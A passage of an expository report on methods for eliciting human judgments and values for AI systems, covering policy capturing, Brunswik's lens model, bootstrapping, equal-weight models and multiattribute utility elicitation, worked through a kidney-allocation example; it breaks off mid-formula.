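# Eliciting Human Judgment and Values for AI Systems: Methods, Assumptions and Failures

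## What it takes to make a judgment explicit

Elicitation is any procedure that draws out a person's judgments or values so that someone can record them in a model. It is needed because people often judge well without being able to say how. A transplant surgeon may rank two patients within a minute but give only a rough account of why. Psychologists have modelled such judgments statistically since 1955, when Kenneth Hammond applied the approach to clinical psychologists (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021, *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*). Economists instead asked when numbers can represent a person's preferences. AI developers now use a version of the same idea when they have people compare a system's outputs and train the system towards the ones people favour.

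A single decision is enough to introduce most of the ideas. One kidney is available, and two patients could receive it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained from the transplant | 12 | 7 |
| Years on the waiting list | 2 | 6 |
| Dependents | 0 | 2 |

Researchers have put very similar choices to the public. A survey for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) asked people to allocate a single kidney between two fictional patients. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented pairs of hypothetical patients to over 400 people, describing each patient with eight facts, including those in the table.

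### Attributes, values and policies

The facts in the table are attributes, or described features of a case (psychologists also call them cues). A weight is a number for how much a given change in one attribute counts relative to changes in the others. Suppose a surgeon gives 1 point for each life-year gained, half a point for each year of waiting and 1 point for each dependent. Patient A scores 12 + 1 + 0 = 13 and patient B scores 7 + 3 + 2 = 12, so A gets the kidney. If each year of waiting counts for 1 point instead, A scores 14 and B scores 15, so B gets the kidney.

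Patient A is ahead by 5 life-years and behind by 4 years of waiting and 2 dependents. So under any weighted sum, A wins exactly when

5 × (weight on life-years) > 4 × (weight on waiting) + 2 × (weight on dependents).

A great many sets of weights satisfy that condition, so one choice by itself reveals very little about the weights behind it.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, whether stated, acted on or left for others to infer. A value is a consideration that the person treats as a reason for preferring some things to others. One such value is that an organ should give as many years of life as possible, and another is that people who have queued should get their turn. Two people can share a preference but hold different values. If one picks patient B because of B's time in the queue and the other because B has dependents, they will disagree once a third patient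 appears who has waited eight years and has no dependents. People can also care about the same attribute for different reasons. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants counted dependents because the transplant would then help more people, and others because it might keep children out of foster care.

A judgment policy is the regular way a person turns the facts of a case into a judgment, whether or not the person can state it. Doherty and colleagues define it as the consistent component of judgment, which reflects the judge's goals, values, training and experience. In their statistical analysis, the policy is the part of the variation in a person's judgments that depends on the attributes of the case, and the rest is a residual. They also object to treating differences between people's policies as "noise", since such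 differences often reflect honest disagreement.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, "policy" instead means a rule for choosing actions. The rule specifies what the system does in each situation, or the probability of each action it might take. In a 1995 posting preserved in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022), Tom Stewart remarked that only a few people, mostly psychologists, used "policy" to mean judgment policy.

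Utility functions and reward functions both assign numbers, but a utility function describes a person and a reward function sets a target for a machine. A utility function gives higher numbers to the options a person prefers, as the surgeon's point score does. A reward function gives a number to what a machine does or brings about, and training adjusts the machine's policy to collect as much reward as possible. Developers often build the reward function from data about people, for instance with a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings), but it can still differ from those people's utility functions.

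### What the numbers mean

Ordinal utilities represent only the order of a person's preferences. If the surgeon prefers A to B, then 13 and 12 represent that preference, and so do 100 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a finite set of options has an ordinal utility function if and only if the person's ranking is complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A).

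Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so their averages aren't meaningful. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has an average of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for an even chance of 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it the better choice. A machine that has to act under uncertainty therefore needs cardinal utilities, which also represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

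The usual way to get it is to ask about lotteries, a method due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the example, this requires a third outcome, in which the kidney spoils and nobody receives it. That outcome is assigned 0 and "A receives it" is assigned 1. The interviewer then asks the surgeon what chance of A receiving the kidney, with spoilage as the alternative, would be exactly as good as B receiving it for certain. If the answer is 3/4, B's utility is 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Values of 1 for spoilage, 4 for B and 5 for A would work equally well, because B is still three quarters of the way from spoilage to A.

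Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person ranks all lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if their preferences meet four conditions. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth, independence, requires that the ranking of two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

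This result does not establish that people meet the conditions, and a well-known case from the economist Maurice Allais suggests that many don't. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the sure $2,400. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is then removed from both options, the choice is between 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 and 33 chances in 100 of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the larger prize. This switch violates independence, because both options lost the same thing, and no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits both choices.

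Nor does it follow that the person has such a function in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raise this about a related theorem of Leonard Savage's: a person's preferences can satisfy the conditions and still be quite disconnected from what the person actually believes and desires, so the beliefs and desires that the mathematics derives from those preferences need not be the person's own. (The same note adds that the expected-utility reading may still be the best explanation of the preferences.)

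Scholars disagree about whether cardinal utility measures strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as such a measure. But Savage, according to *Expected utility* (2002), warned against confusing lottery-based utility with the older, riskless notion of utility, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". In the kidney lottery, the same answer can have different explanations. A surgeon who answers 3/4 may think B is nearly as good a recipient as A, or may simply hate the thought of wasting an organ.

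The theory has two other limits that matter for AI. Its numbers can't be compared between people without extra assumptions, so two surgeons who both assign 0.75 to B may not care equally about that outcome. The theory also leaves out the reasons behind a preference, which are what this report means by values.

### The steps the methods share

Turning a judgment into a model takes roughly the same steps whether the material is a hospital's old records or survey answers. The first step is to choose the cases and the attributes. Keswani and colleagues drew theirs from transplant practice and earlier studies, and included past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. An attribute the designer leaves out can't receive a weight, however much people care about it.

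Next, the designer collects evidence of what people want. In the kidney study, participants made 60 comparisons per session. Other designers ask people for their weights directly or observe what they do. The designer then needs a response model, which is an assumption about how what a person wants relates to what the person says or does, including errors. Keswani and colleagues modeled the log odds of choosing patient A as A's weighted score minus B's. With weights of 0.3 per life-year, 0.2 per year of waiting and 0.2 per dependent, A leads by 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.3, which makes the chance of choosing A about 57%. A surgeon with those weights would therefore still choose B about 43% of the time.

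The next step is fitting, in which a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Finally, someone checks the result and uses it, perhaps to rank a waiting list or train another system.

The response model can badly misrepresent a person's judgments without anyone noticing. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, some people treated dependents as a yes-or-no question, so that patient B's two would count the same as one. Others treated waiting time as a threshold after learning that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A weighted sum fits neither approach. This mismatch between the form a model assumes and the way a person judges is called misspecification. More data of the same kind will not fix it, because the weights will only become more precise estimates of a compromise the person never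 made.

### Predicting a person or guiding a machine

Around 1960, a US Air Force laboratory wanted to assign recruits to jobs so as to maximise their total value to the service, but nobody had figures for how valuable each person would be in each job. Joe Ward and colleagues reasoned that the counsellors who made the assignments must be estimating something like this value, so they fitted regression equations to the counsellors' judgments and used the predictions to fill in the missing figures. They called this "policy capturing".

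Ward later proposed an alternative called "policy specifying", which the Brunswik Society page also describes. The judge looks at the model's output and someone changes the model, and they repeat this until the output is what the judge wants. Ward thought this made it easier for judges to express interactions, where the importance of one attribute depends on another.

Capturing a judgment yields a model that predicts the person, while specifying it aims at a model the person would endorse as a guide. Suppose the surgeon, when tired, tends to pick whichever patient's file is on top. A good predictor has to include that tendency, but a good guide has to leave it out. Keswani and colleagues make the same distinction about changes of mind, saying that alignment should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. Choices alone don't show whether reflection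 or fatigue caused them. Nor can a regression on past answers establish the person's considered preference, which is what they would prefer after adequate information and reflection.

### Four tests of validity

The simplest test is whether a person gives the same answer to the same case on another day. In the kidney study, people changed their answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and more often when more attributes conflicted. This inconsistency limits how well a model can predict their answers. If someone departs from their usual answer to a case one time in five, a model that always gives the same answer to that case can match at most four in five of their responses.

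The standard way to check a model's fit is to hold some cases back, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the person's judgments of the held-out cases. Doherty and colleagues describe a study of 16 insurance managers who judged job applicants, in which correlations on held-out cases ran from .45 to .70. Accurate predictions do not show that the model copies the person's thinking. According to Doherty and colleagues, hundreds of studies have produced useful models that need not mirror the mental steps of judgment.

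Agreement between methods is harder to get. If a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to that person's judgments both measure one policy, they should roughly match. In a study of faculty salaries with 40 judges, the fitted weights predicted every judge's held-out judgments better than the stated weights did. So when methods disagree, the evidence can still favor one of them, at least as a predictor.

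The last test is whether the person endorses the explicit version of their judgment. The closest this older work comes is a recognition experiment. Forty accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and 11 returned later to look for their own policy among all 40, laid out as rows of numbers. Seven found it, though a guess would succeed only about one time in forty. That is impressive for people who supposedly lack insight into their own judgment. But people can recognise a policy as theirs and be dismayed by it, so testing endorsement also requires asking them whether, having seen the policy, they would want it applied.

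The same model can pass one test and fail another. A model of the tired surgeon, for example, might pass the prediction test but fail the endorsement test. Which failure matters more depends on what the model is for.

### What alignment research means by "values"

The AI research that most often claims to capture human values is called value alignment. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) audited 94 papers from this field in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers that cite them, and kept those that dealt substantively with values. Two annotators reviewed each paper using a list of questions.

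Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described what "values" meant. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

Smart and colleagues concede that the 87% is no surprise, since a sample of papers that cite work on learning from human feedback was bound to be full of preferences and utility maximisation. The 79% is more informative, because nothing about the training method stops a researcher from defining a term. It is also less reliable, because annotators agreed on that question about 75% of the time, and much of that agreement could have come from chance. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support. It reviewed 172 papers from a separate database search and found that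 definitions of value alignment itself were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

Smart and colleagues go further and argue that preference optimisation commits researchers to believing that values are individual, static and ultimately a single quantity, a claim that seems too strong. A utility function over kidney patients can include life-years, fairness to the queue and the needs of dependents, and it can put other people's interests ahead of the surgeon's own. The surgeon's weighted sum rests on a narrower assumption, that these considerations trade off against each other at fixed rates.

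The bigger problem with the stand-in is the information it discards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that people may act against their values because circumstances constrain them or because another value was at stake, and that a dataset of choices often lacks the information to tell. A record that the surgeon chose B does not show whether the surgeon did so because of the queue or the dependents. Often it does not even show whose choice it was. Of the audited papers, 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

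## Inferring a person's policy from past judgments

The most direct way to use a record of judgments is judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, which doesn't require the judge to explain anything. A researcher shows a judge many cases, regresses the judgments on the cases' attributes, and treats the resulting weights as the judge's policy.

Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, illustrate the steps with a study of bail decisions in Britain. The researchers picked nine attributes, such as the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's community ties, after reading the legal guidelines, interviewing judges and watching hearings. They mailed 41 hypothetical cases to 81 judges, who chose between bail, bail with conditions and custody. Seven of the cases were duplicates, which showed whether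 a judge would decide the same way twice, and the researchers used another seven to test the fitted models. Afterwards the judges ranked the attributes by importance.

The standard analysis fits a separate equation to each judge. For the transplant surgeon it would be

rating = a + b₁ × (life-years) + b₂ × (years waiting) + b₃ × (dependents) + error,

and the computer picks the values of a and the b's that make the squared errors add up to as little as possible. Researchers often standardise the attributes and the ratings first, so that each is measured in standard deviations from its own mean. A standardised weight of 0.5 on waiting then means that a patient whose wait is one standard deviation longer gets a rating half a standard deviation higher, other things equal.

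### The lens model

The theory behind the method came from research on perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, say that Fritz Heider had the original idea and his colleague Egon Brunswik developed it. A person can't perceive an object's size or distance directly and must infer it from signs such as how clear it looks or its image on the retina, any of which can mislead. Brunswik drew these signs as a lens, with lines on one side connecting them to the object's true state and lines on the other connecting them to the person's judgment. The judgment is accurate to the extent that the two sets of lines match.

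Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the model to clinical psychology in 1955. Ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the median correlation between the clinicians' estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) A regression of the actual scores on the four most valid Rorschach attributes reached 0.48, so the typical clinician did almost as well as the best-fitting weighted sum of those attributes. Hammond also fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.85, much higher than the 0.48 for predicting the patients' IQ scores.

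### The lens model equation

In 1964 Hammond and colleagues worked out how the two sides of the lens combine to determine accuracy, and Tucker put the result in the form that researchers still use:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes (the criterion).
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the attributes.
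- R_s is the same thing for the judge, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that fits them best.
- G is the match between the two weighted sums.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained.

The derivation starts by standardising the outcomes and the judgments, so that each has a variance of 1 and their correlation equals their covariance. Regressing both on the same attributes splits each into a predicted part and a residual. A least-squares residual is uncorrelated with every attribute, and therefore with any weighted sum of them, so each side's predicted part has zero covariance with the other side's residual. This leaves the covariance between the predicted parts and the covariance between the residuals, each of which is a correlation times two standard deviations. The predicted parts have standard deviations R_e and R_s and correlate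 at G, which gives the first term. The residuals have standard deviations √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and correlate at C, which gives the second.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these statistics for 259 task environments from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. Putting them into the equation gives

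0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.613 × 0.600 ≈ 0.512 + 0.018 = 0.53.

The average accuracy was actually 0.55. The equation is exact for an individual judge but not for averages, because the average of a product is higher than the product of the averages when the factors rise and fall together. Suppose G and R_s are both 1 in one environment and both 0.5 in another. Their product averages 0.625, but the product of their averages is 0.5625. In the meta-analysis, G and R_s correlated at 0.42, so judges whose weights fitted the environment better also tended to apply them more consistently.

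These averages describe judgment in the laboratory more than judgment at work. Only 48 of the environments came from field studies, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero when an experimental paper didn't report it.

### Replacing the judge with the model

An equation fitted to a judge gives the same answer to the same case every time. If it replaces the judge, R_s becomes 1, the second term disappears, and accuracy is G·R_e. Across the 259 environments, G·R_e averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. So a model fitted only to a judge's past judgments, with no outcome data, would typically be more accurate than that judge. Psychologists call this bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name).

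Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when it should happen. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the model's shows that the model wins when

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The left side is the accuracy a judge loses by straying from their own weighted sum through boredom, fatigue or distraction, as when a surgeon favors whichever file is on top. The right side is the accuracy the judge gains from sound knowledge that the weighted sum misses. For example, a surgeon may notice that a patient is too frail for the operation when frailty isn't among the recorded attributes.

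Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and those of the typical model of a psychologist correlated 0.31. This small gain also appeared when Goldberg built the models on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones. The average of the 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average correlated slightly less, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the individual inconsistency (R_s rose from 0.77 to 0.89), so the model had less of it to remove.

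Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed 52 tasks, leaving out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, but the order reversed when they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, so it's unclear whether experts or novices benefit more.

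They count 42 tasks in the model's favor, but their task-by-task list is less one-sided, with 35 gains, 11 losses and 6 differences that round to zero. The worst losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, all came from one study in which clinicians and students estimated IQ from Rorschach results. With ten attributes, its 30 patients were too few for stable weights, so the losses may reflect the small sample as much as the judges' skill. The model also did worse than agency managers at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, polygraph examiners at detecting lies, and general practitioners at matching an expert's guideline on antidepressants. It made no difference in four weather forecasting tasks, where forecasters are very consistent.

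The way a researcher scales the attributes can change whether a person or the model of that person predicts better. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than the models of their own judgments. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios were highly skewed, so he rescaled them and refitted the models. After that, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were fitted to.

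### Random and equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes had argued in 1971 that bootstrapping works because the model extracts the valid principles a judge follows and drops the errors in following them. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). A research assistant had generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several tasks, making sure only that each attribute counted in the right direction. A model that distils an expert's knowledge should easily beat random weights, but the models of experts often didn't.

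Seven years later Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave these correlations with the true outcomes:

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
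| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weighting, which adds up the standardised attributes, beat the models of the judges on all five tasks. On three of them, it also beat weights fitted to the outcomes. According to Dawes, fitted weights need roughly 15 or 20 cases per attribute to reliably beat equal weights on new data.

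This is possible because the exact weights often matter little. If two attributes, X and Y, are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though they put the larger weight on different attributes. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93.

When a model of a judge's ratings predicts outcomes well, that is poor evidence that the judge used the right weights, because almost any weights with the right signs would also predict well. Experts contribute by identifying which features matter. In a study by Einhorn, pathologists coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features predicted survival. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad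 at combining it.

This robustness holds only when the attributes are uncorrelated or positively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at only 0.5. This limit matters for decisions about values. Hard choices tend to involve negatively correlated attributes, because an option that is better on everything needs no weighing. For the two kidney patients, doubling the weight on waiting time was enough to change who got the organ.

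### When there is no right answer to check against

Every term in the lens model equation except R_s requires a measured outcome, such as a diagnosis or a grade. Without one, a researcher can still fit a judge's weights and see how well they predict the judge's decisions, but can't say whether the model is more accurate than the person. Dhami and Mumpower report that most studies using the lens model lack a measured outcome. The outcome can be hard to get, or the question may have no definitive answer.

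Goldberg recommended bootstrapping for cases where nobody knows the outcomes. He reasoned that if models beat judges wherever the two can be compared, it's fair to assume they would elsewhere. This extrapolation is reasonable when there is a fact that nobody has measured, such as whether a caller to a suicide prevention center will attempt suicide. It doesn't apply to the question of how many life-years a year on the waiting list is worth. Follow-up records could show whether a surgeon predicts life-years well, but no later event could show whether the surgeon weighs them correctly against waiting time.

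Some researchers use another expert's judgment as the standard instead. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks of this kind, with an average gain of 0.03 and a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, which is too wide to show whether the model does better or worse than the expert it is based on. Even a clear gain would show only that the model agrees with the second expert more than the first expert does.

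The model can still be defended on the weaker ground that it removes the effects of the surgeon's tiredness, but it also removes the exceptions the surgeon made for a good reason.

A dispute in Denver shows how people can make progress without a right answer. In 1974 the city's police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated what a bullet should accomplish from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three concerns: stopping an attacker from firing back, serious injury, and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the concerns, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting them equally. The city council and the other parties accepted the bullet this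 produced.

Equal weights were a compromise, and no outcome showed that they were correct. The result was easy to accept because the chosen bullet stopped attackers better than the standard one and was also less likely to injure, so replacing the standard bullet required no trade-off between the two.

### Comparing stated and fitted weights

Judges can also say how much each attribute matters to them. Researchers have often compared these stated weights with the fitted weights, and the two tend to differ. Hammond's clinicians couldn't accurately describe the weights they had used, and among the 40 judges of faculty salaries, the fitted weights predicted better than the stated ones in every case.

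*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) compared the weights general practitioners said they gave to patient attributes with the weights fitted to their decisions about whether to prescribe drugs for hypothetical patients. Each patient had 12 or 13 attributes, but on average only four influenced a doctor's decisions. The stated weights matched the fitted ones moderately well, though the doctors overrated the importance of some attributes. The doctors also agreed with one another more in how they described their decisions than in how they made them.

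Part of the difference could come from the statistical test. Harries counted an attribute as used only if its weight differed significantly from zero, and with a limited number of cases a small but real influence can fail that test. This would make policies look simpler than they are, but it wouldn't explain why a doctor calls an attribute important when its fitted weight is near zero.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. Reilly and Doherty argued that asking for weights is a bad test, because people may know their policy without being able to put numbers on it. Their recognition experiments, in which most returning students picked out their own policy from a large set, support this. Harries also ran a recognition task, but she rejected both the idea that the doctors had insight they couldn't state and the idea that linear modelling had created the mismatch. The stated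 weights resembled the pattern of what doctors chose to look at more than the pattern of what changed their decisions. A doctor who always checks a patient's smoking history might sincerely call it important even if it rarely affects the prescription.

Harries also found support for the possibility that people state an ideal policy, which guides where they look. If so, the fitted weights are the better guide to what the doctor will do next, but the stated ones may be closer to what the doctor thinks should be done. For a model meant to predict, that settles the matter in favor of the fitted weights. For a model meant to guide a machine, it doesn't. (Researchers have better ways to ask for weights than a simple importance rating.)

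### Limits of the fitted weights

Regression can't separate the effects of attributes that always occur together. Suppose that in a hospital's records, the patients who have waited longest are always the ones who have been on dialysis longest. The surgeon might care about only one of the two, and adding similar records wouldn't show which. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether any amount of such data could single out one set of values. The model will still predict well until the hospital changes its rules and the patients who have waited longest are no longer always the ones who have been on dialysis longest.

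Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gave an example in which one attribute correlates 0.4 with the judgments, a second correlates 0 with them, and the two correlate 0.707 with each other. The standardised weights are 0.80 and −0.57. Hoffman pointed out that the second attribute would get this substantial negative weight even if the judge had never seen it. He proposed reporting relative weights instead, multiplying each weight by the attribute's correlation with the judgments and dividing by R_s². In this example they are 1 and 0. This solves the problem for attributes uncorrelated with the judgments, but not for waiting time and dialysis, which would both correlate with the surgeon's decisions.

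A researcher can break such correlations by inventing cases that combine the attributes at random. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory environments had uncorrelated attributes, and none of the field environments did. But invented cases may be unlike anything the judge normally sees. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases from the situations they meant to generalize to, and Kaufmann and colleagues complain that many studies citing him don't do this. The choice of cases also changes the weights. If every patient in the sample has waited between two and three years, waiting time will get a small standardised weight even if the surgeon cares about it a lot.

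Attributes can also be missing altogether. C averaged 0.13 in environments where judges had to pick out the relevant facts themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information the investigators had left out. Detecting an omitted attribute this way again requires a measured outcome, because without one the omission looks like inconsistency.

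Hoffman called a fitted model of a judge "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces the relation between the facts and the judgment, whether or not the judge actually weighs and adds those facts. Hammond and his colleagues went further in 1964, concluding that the clinicians' thinking was nearly identical to multiple regression, but in 1996 Hammond admitted to having overemphasised regression. Other researchers have since fitted judgments with models designed to follow simple decision heuristics.

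Dawes explained in 1972 why weighted sums fit so many judgments. They approximate almost any rule in which an increase in an attribute always moves the judgment in the same direction, whatever the other attributes are. The approximation improves as the attributes are measured with more error. For example, a doctor might treat only patients who score above a cutoff on each of two tests. With perfect tests, the boundary between treated and untreated patients has a sharp corner. Errors in the test scores round the corner off, and with enough error the boundary comes close to the straight line that a weighted sum would give.

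The psychologists in Goldberg's study are an example of this. *Man versus Model of Man* had described their judgments with weighted sums, which predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did. A reanalysis of the same judgments, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), found that models fitted them better when the models also included how scattered the scores in each profile were. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) compared the weights in the original sums with weights fitted to the actual diagnoses, and found that the psychologists had given too much weight to signs of illness relative to signs of health. Ganzach could identify this as an error only because the patients' diagnoses were known.

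## Building a value model by direct questioning

Regression needs a stock of past judgments, which doesn't exist for many decisions, such as where to build an airport. Decision analysts therefore ask the person for the parts of a value model one at a time and combine them with arithmetic. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) set out the standard version of this method to help a confused but conscientious decision maker work out trade-offs between conflicting objectives. The result is a multiattribute value function, a formula that scores each option on all its attributes together. If the average scores of gambles also rank them correctly, the formula is a multiattribute utility function.

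*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) divides decision analysis into structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the person's preferences and evaluating the options. Keeney thought quantifying preferences was the weakest of these steps.

### From objectives to a score

The analyst starts by asking for objectives, such as being fair to people who have queued. Each objective then needs a measurable attribute, with a range from the worst level the model has to handle to the best. For the transplant surgeon, suppose the attributes are the three from the kidney example, with ranges of 0–20 life-years, 0–10 years of waiting and 0–4 dependents.

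The analyst next builds a value function for each attribute, which turns its levels into scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A common method is midvalue splitting, which *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) describes step by step. The analyst asks the surgeon for the number of life-years at which going from 0 to that number is worth as much as going from that number to 20. "Worth as much" means that the surgeon would give up the same amount of some other attribute for either improvement. If the surgeon says 8, then 8 life-years score 0.5. The surgeon then splits the ranges from 0 to 8 and from 8 to 20 in the same way to find the levels that score 0.25 and 0.75. As a check, the analyst asks whether going from the 0.25 level to the 0.5 level is worth as much as going from the 0.5 level to the 0.75 level. If it isn't,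 the surgeon revises the middle point.

A surgeon who answers 10, then 5 and 15, has a linear value function. With linear functions for all three attributes, patient A's 12 life-years score 12/20 = 0.6 and patient B's 7 life-years score 7/20 = 0.35.

In this kind of model, an attribute's weight is the value of moving from the bottom of its range to the top, relative to the same move on the other attributes. In swing weighting, the surgeon compares these moves, or swings, directly. They imagine a patient at the bottom of all three ranges and pick the attribute they would most like to raise to the top. If that is life-years, its swing gets 100 points, and the surgeon rates the other swings against it. If waiting and dependents get 50 points each, dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for life-years and 0.25 for each of the other two.

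The analyst can find the weights by asking what would make two options equally good. For example, suppose two patients have no dependents. One would gain 5 life-years and has waited ten years, and the other has just joined the list. The analyst asks how many life-years the newcomer would have to gain to be an equally good candidate. If the answer is 15, ten years of waiting are worth 10 life-years. That is half the life-year range, so waiting gets half the weight of life-years. The analyst uses a similar trade-off question to find the weight for dependents.

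The third method is the standard gamble, the kind of lottery question used earlier to compare a sure transplant for B with a risk of wasting the kidney. To find the weight on life-years, the analyst asks the surgeon to choose between a sure option, a patient who would gain 20 life-years but has no waiting time and no dependents, and a gamble. The gamble gives a probability p of a patient at the top of all three ranges, and otherwise a patient at the bottom of all three. The weight is the value of p at which the surgeon finds the two options equally good. Gambles can also replace midvalue splitting, but the answers then depend partly on the surgeon's attitude to risk. A surgeon whose midvalue is 10 life-years might still prefer a sure 10 to an even chance of 20 or nothing.

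The last step is to multiply each score by its weight and add up:

A: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.35

B: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.45

So B gets the kidney.

### When adding is legitimate

Adding up the scores makes sense only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, which means that the surgeon's trade-offs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. The attributes can still be correlated among patients. The analyst can test for independence by repeating a trade-off question with the other attributes set at different levels. If ten years of waiting are worth 10 life-years when comparing patients with no dependents, they should also be worth 10 life-years when comparing patients with four.

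Sun and colleagues add difference independence, which requires that the gap in value between two levels of an attribute stay the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. Whether this condition is necessary depends on how the analyst asks the questions. Smith and Dyer recount their own disagreement about this in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022). Smith argued that mutual preferential independence is enough to ensure additivity, and Dyer agreed but had a reservation about value functions that analysts define separately for each attribute. With three or more attributes, mutual preferential independence guarantees that some set of value functions adds up to the right ranking. An analyst who asks people to compare the sizes of improvements directly, without trading them against another attribute, also needs difference independence to be sure of having found that set.

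Gambles require a further condition. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it don't depend on where the others are fixed. Keeney's main theorem covers three or more attributes. Suppose life-years are utility independent of the rest, and the trade-off between life-years and each other attribute doesn't depend on the remaining ones. Then the utility function is either additive,

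u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃,

or multiplicative,

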